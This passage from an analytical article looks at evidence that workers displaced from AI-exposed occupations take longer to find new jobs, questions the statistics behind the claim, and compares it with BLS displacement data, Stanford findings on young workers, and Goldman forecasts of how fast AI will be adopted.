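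Workers aged 35 and over from AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also took fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job alongside the new one. Mei called this "an encouraging sign" for recent graduates, though Goldman cautioned that it was too early to judge differences by education or geography.

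The two delays may not show that age matters, because Lichtenberg's wording could mean that Goldman compared each age group either with all other displaced workers or only with those of the same age. Suppose other displaced workers take 15 weeks to return to full-time work if they are under 35 and 17 weeks if they are older, an average of 16, while people from AI-exposed jobs take 19 and 21 weeks. The delays are then three and five weeks when measured against the average, as in Goldman's result, but both are four weeks when measured against people of the same age.

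According to the subheading of Lichtenberg's article, the new job is "an AI-exposed job, too," but it gives no share, so it doesn't establish that most of these workers landed in jobs as exposed as the ones they lost. Many would land in such jobs even if they had no special difficulty getting out of exposed work. In Huckfeldt's data, between a third and a half of displaced workers found work in their old occupation, depending on how finely occupations were divided. If 35% return to the same occupation and 40% of the other available jobs are AI-exposed, 61% end up in an exposed job.

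### A different survey and a different way of choosing occupations

Mei could not follow these workers for ten years, so the October note uses the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey that Huckfeldt used, as did Braxton and Taska.

| | April note | October note |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | More than 20,000, displaced or not | More than 15,000, all displaced |
| Years of job losses | About four decades | 2016–2025 |
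| Ages | Two cohorts as they grew older | 20 and over |
| Occupations of interest | Those that technology had shrunk most | Those exposed to AI |
| Longest follow-up for the main group | Ten years or more | About one year |

According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), interviewers add the supplement every other January to a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They ask adults whether they lost a job in the past three calendar years because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The listed reasons do not include AI, so a translator replaced by software could truthfully answer that the employer abolished the position. Mei therefore had to identify AI-exposed workers by the jobs they lost.

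The supplement covers recent immigrants and adults of all ages, including the people born from 1965 through 1979 who are missing from the April data. But it goes back only three years, so the October note is not evidence for or against the ten-year earnings gaps in the April study.

Exposure scores usually start from a list of the tasks in each occupation. In a widely used version by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, raters judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In simplified form,

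exposure = (a + ½b) / n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number that a language model could speed up this much by itself, and b is the number that would also need additional software. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, of which eight are in the first category and six in the second, the score is 0.55.

A score like this measures what AI could do, even if no employer has tried it. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, instead uses records of how people use the AI model Claude. The choice affects who counts as exposed, because an occupation can have many tasks suited to AI but few workers who use it.

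Scoring occupations in advance avoids the hindsight in the April method, but it makes the similar results harder to explain, because employers will keep hiring in some exposed occupations, as banks did with tellers in the 1990s. Suppose AI had made jobs scarcer for only a quarter of the displaced workers in Mei's exposed group and had no effect on the rest. An average delay of one month would then require a four-month delay for that quarter, far longer than the average delay the April study found in the occupations technology had shrunk most. Either AI's effects were already widespread in 2025, or something else was also slowing these workers' searches.

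One possible explanation for the delay is the "low-hire, low-fire" job market that Lichtenberg describes, in which employers dismiss few people but also advertise few openings. Such a market would lengthen everyone's search, and it would widen the gap between the two groups if hiring was weakest in office work. The older surveys in Mei's sample could show whether the gap existed before ChatGPT. If people from the same occupations already took two weeks longer than others to find work, for example, only the remaining two weeks of the 2025 delay would be new.

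Most people in the exposed group probably did not lose their jobs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Goldman had counted 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI. Even if all of them had happened in 2025, they would equal about 8% of the 2.5 million people displaced in an average year from 2023 through 2025. If a third of displaced workers came from AI-exposed jobs, the 208,000 would be about a quarter of that group. Employers' explanations are uncertain evidence, since some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and others may not admit that software replaced anyone.

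### How many people had been out of work for a year

The supplement's latest round covers job losses from January 2023 through December 2025, so "since 2025" can only mean during 2025. Interviewers collected the answers in January 2026, when people who had lost a job in January 2025 had had a year to find another and those who had lost one in November had had about two months.

By a rough count, there can be little direct evidence for the one-year figure. Five rounds of the survey cover the period in Mei's sample, so each supplied about 3,000 displaced workers. Each round covers three years of job losses, which suggests that about 1,000 people in the sample were displaced in 2025. If a twelfth of them lost their jobs in January, about 83 had been followed for a full year. If a third of those came from AI-exposed jobs, Mei would be comparing about 28 people from those jobs with 55 others.

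If 30% of the exposed group and 20% of the others were unemployed, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points because the groups are so small. Finding the 83 people would also be difficult, because the BLS lists the year of the job loss among its questions but not the month.

Mei therefore probably used a larger group, a statistical projection, or both. One method is to estimate the chance of finding work in each month after a job loss, using everyone who had been out of work that long, and then combine the monthly chances into a one-year figure. The estimates for the early months would be based on hundreds of people, but those for the last few months would be based on very few people from 2025, or on data from earlier years and the assumption that nothing had changed.

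Mei could also have counted everyone displaced in 2025 who was unemployed in January 2026. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a 10-point gap. But the average person in that group had lost a job only about six months earlier, so a gap could reflect when workers lost their jobs rather than their chances of finding new ones. Suppose 15% of all jobless workers find work each month, whatever job they lost. If one group lost its jobs in mid-July and the other at the start of September, 38% of the first and 48% of the second would still be out of work in mid-January, a 10-point gap due entirely to the difference in dates.

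Unfinished job searches also affect the estimate of a one-month delay. Nobody displaced in 2025 could have reported a completed search much longer than a year, and people displaced that autumn could have completed only short ones. If Mei averaged only completed searches, the true delay is probably longer than a month. The one-month estimate is still better supported than the one-year figure, because everyone displaced in 2025 can provide some information on how quickly people find work.

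### What happened to displaced workers of every kind

Government figures from the same survey show that more people lost jobs than in the previous round, and that fewer of those who found work matched their old pay.

| | Jobs lost 2021–23 | Jobs lost 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 6.3 million | 7.4 million |
| All displaced workers: unemployed when interviewed | 16.4% | 19.3% |
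| Held the lost job at least three years: working again when interviewed | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Held the lost job at least three years, full-time before and after: earning at least their old pay | About 62% | About 49% |

These figures cover workers in every occupation, and much of the change had little to do with office software. The number of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years rose by 746,000. Manufacturing accounted for 215,000 of the increase, or 29%, though much factory work is physical and can't be done by a language model.

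The reemployment figures are not clear evidence of an AI effect either. Among long-serving workers displaced from sales and office occupations, which include many of the jobs most exposed to AI, 69.2% were working again. This was the highest rate of any major occupational group, although the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics considers the groups little different. The figures by industry are worse for white-collar workers. About 31% of those displaced from finance and from professional and technical services were unemployed, compared with 13.5% of those from manufacturing. AI could have contributed to that, but so could a slump in office hiring with other causes.

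Inflation probably explains some of the fall from 62% to 49%. The BLS compares pay in the old and new jobs, apparently without adjusting for prices, which rose by about 18% between January 2021 and January 2024. A clerk who lost a $1,000-a-week job at the start of that period and later earned $1,050 would count as recovered, even though the new pay would buy about 11% less. Prices rose roughly half as much over the next three years, so fewer people would have matched their old pay in dollars even if new jobs had been just as good. Employers were also competing unusually hard for workers in 2021 and 2022.

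### Young people who were never hired

Mei's sample cannot include people who were never hired. If 20 of a firm's 100 junior accountants leave for other jobs each year and the firm replaces only 10 of them, it has dismissed no one, but 10 graduates it would once have hired have to look elsewhere.

The best-known evidence on these missing jobs comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab that used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore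 about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people, with little increase in departures. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay changed little.

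They also found that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it grew for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. A language model trained on text could plausibly replace a new graduate's knowledge of tax rules more easily than a senior accountant's sense of which clients are hiding something.

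Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive patterns and do not claim to know how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations began before people widely used generative AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimated a 16% relative decline after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring. In the 2026 revision, the adjusted estimates still show a relative decline but depend more on the exact method.

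AI could not have caused the differences that appeared before people used it widely, but higher interest rates might have. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive for companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that interest rates explain the whole gap. Young workers in exposed occupations had gained ground during the pandemic but had fallen back to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. They then fell below it, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the technology hiring boom is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, an early decline with another cause may have continued alongside an effect of AI.

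Edlich and Slok reached almost the opposite conclusion about how employers adjust. Across 321 occupations, they found that heavy AI use had no detectable effect on employment but came with a 6.7% fall in real wage growth after 2023, concentrated among low-paid workers. Both results could be right, since a fall in hiring at ages 22 to 25 may be too small to detect in an occupation's total employment. If exposed workers are keeping their jobs while their pay falls behind, a study of displaced workers will not measure that harm either.

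The Stanford pattern also differs from the one Briggs found in the past. In 17 of the 25 occupations on the October list, the decline came more from people leaving than from reduced hiring, according to 赵. If employers are adjusting to AI mainly by not hiring, displaced workers account for a smaller share of the total harm than they did when computers replaced typists. They could still fare as badly as Mei reports, because a laid-off bookkeeper has to apply to firms that have stopped hiring graduates.

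### Whether the past is a guide to AI

The ten-year losses in the April note are a guide to losses from AI only if the workers, the pace of change and the jobs available afterward are similar to those in the earlier displacements it studied. Some of the differences suggest larger losses from AI, and others suggest smaller ones.

A college degree may protect workers less than it used to, because AI can do parts of many jobs that require one, while earlier office technology mostly replaced clerks. College-educated workers in the April study lost about half as much as others, which Mei and Rindels attributed to their ability to move into more analytical occupations. A bookkeeper laid off in 1995, for example, could become a financial analyst, a job that computers made more valuable, but AI can now do part of that job too.

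Good timing may also have helped the first workers affected by AI. In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Goldman's finding that the mismatch between workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level. The Goldman economists Peng and Walker, quoted by the Miami Herald, wrote that early AI deployment "coincided with a labor shortage in the most AI-exposed occupations." An employer that cannot fill ten vacancies can use AI to do that work without laying anyone off. Once the vacancies are gone, further automation has to reduce the number of people employed.

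How fast an occupation shrinks matters because employers can manage a slow decline through retirements and resignations. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by 25%, employers stop hiring, and 5% of the remaining workers leave for their own reasons each year.

| Time in which the occupation shrinks by 25% | Workers who leave anyway | Workers who have to be displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 40% | None |
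| Five years | 23% | 2% |
| Three years | 14% | 11% |

Over ten years, employers would even have to hire some replacements. Over three, they would dismiss about one worker in nine.

Goldman expects AI's adoption to take around ten years, and its October report found that only 23% of American establishments used AI in some of their regular work, according to 赵. People displaced in 2025 therefore experienced only an early stage of the change. If adoption speeds up, many workers from the same occupation will be looking for jobs at once, and their searches could take much longer than Mei found. Slower adoption would give schools and employers time to respond. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman found students are already choosing majors that lead to less exposed jobs.

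New occupations are the main reason for optimism. Goldman's economists, quoted by Fortune, note that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist 85 years ago. That share grew by an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year. At that pace, occupations created during a ten-year transition would employ about 7% of workers by its end, slightly less than the 9% Goldman expects AI to displace. Older occupations can also grow, so the total number of jobs need not fall.

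New jobs often go to different people from those who lost theirs. In December, Goldman compared its count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. The gain is larger than the loss, but an insurance underwriter who loses a desk job in Hartford is unlikely to become an electrician at a building site in Texas, and may have to take a large pay cut if there is no similar job available. The April study found lasting losses for displaced workers during four decades in which the American economy created tens of millions of jobs.

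American policy may also have made past losses worse. Wilkins objects that "scarring" sounds like a natural process, even though severance pay, taxes on automation, job placement programs and more say for workers could change the outcome. The trial of federal job centers lends this argument some support because people who could get help from staff earned more than those who could not. If that help were more widely available, workers displaced by AI might do better than those in the April study.

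Other evidence suggests that policy can reduce the losses but not prevent them. Workers at Dutch firms that automated lost income despite a more generous welfare state, and benefits replaced only a small part of what they lost. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses from occupational decline in Sweden and the United States. Advance warning of a layoff doesn't seem to help much either. In the BLS figures, 67.2% of long-serving workers who received written notice were working again by January 2026, compared with 65.0% of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

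Those comparisons concern earnings and employment. Severance pay or wage insurance could protect a household's savings without improving the next job, so policy may have more effect on the delayed home purchases in the April study than on the lost earnings.
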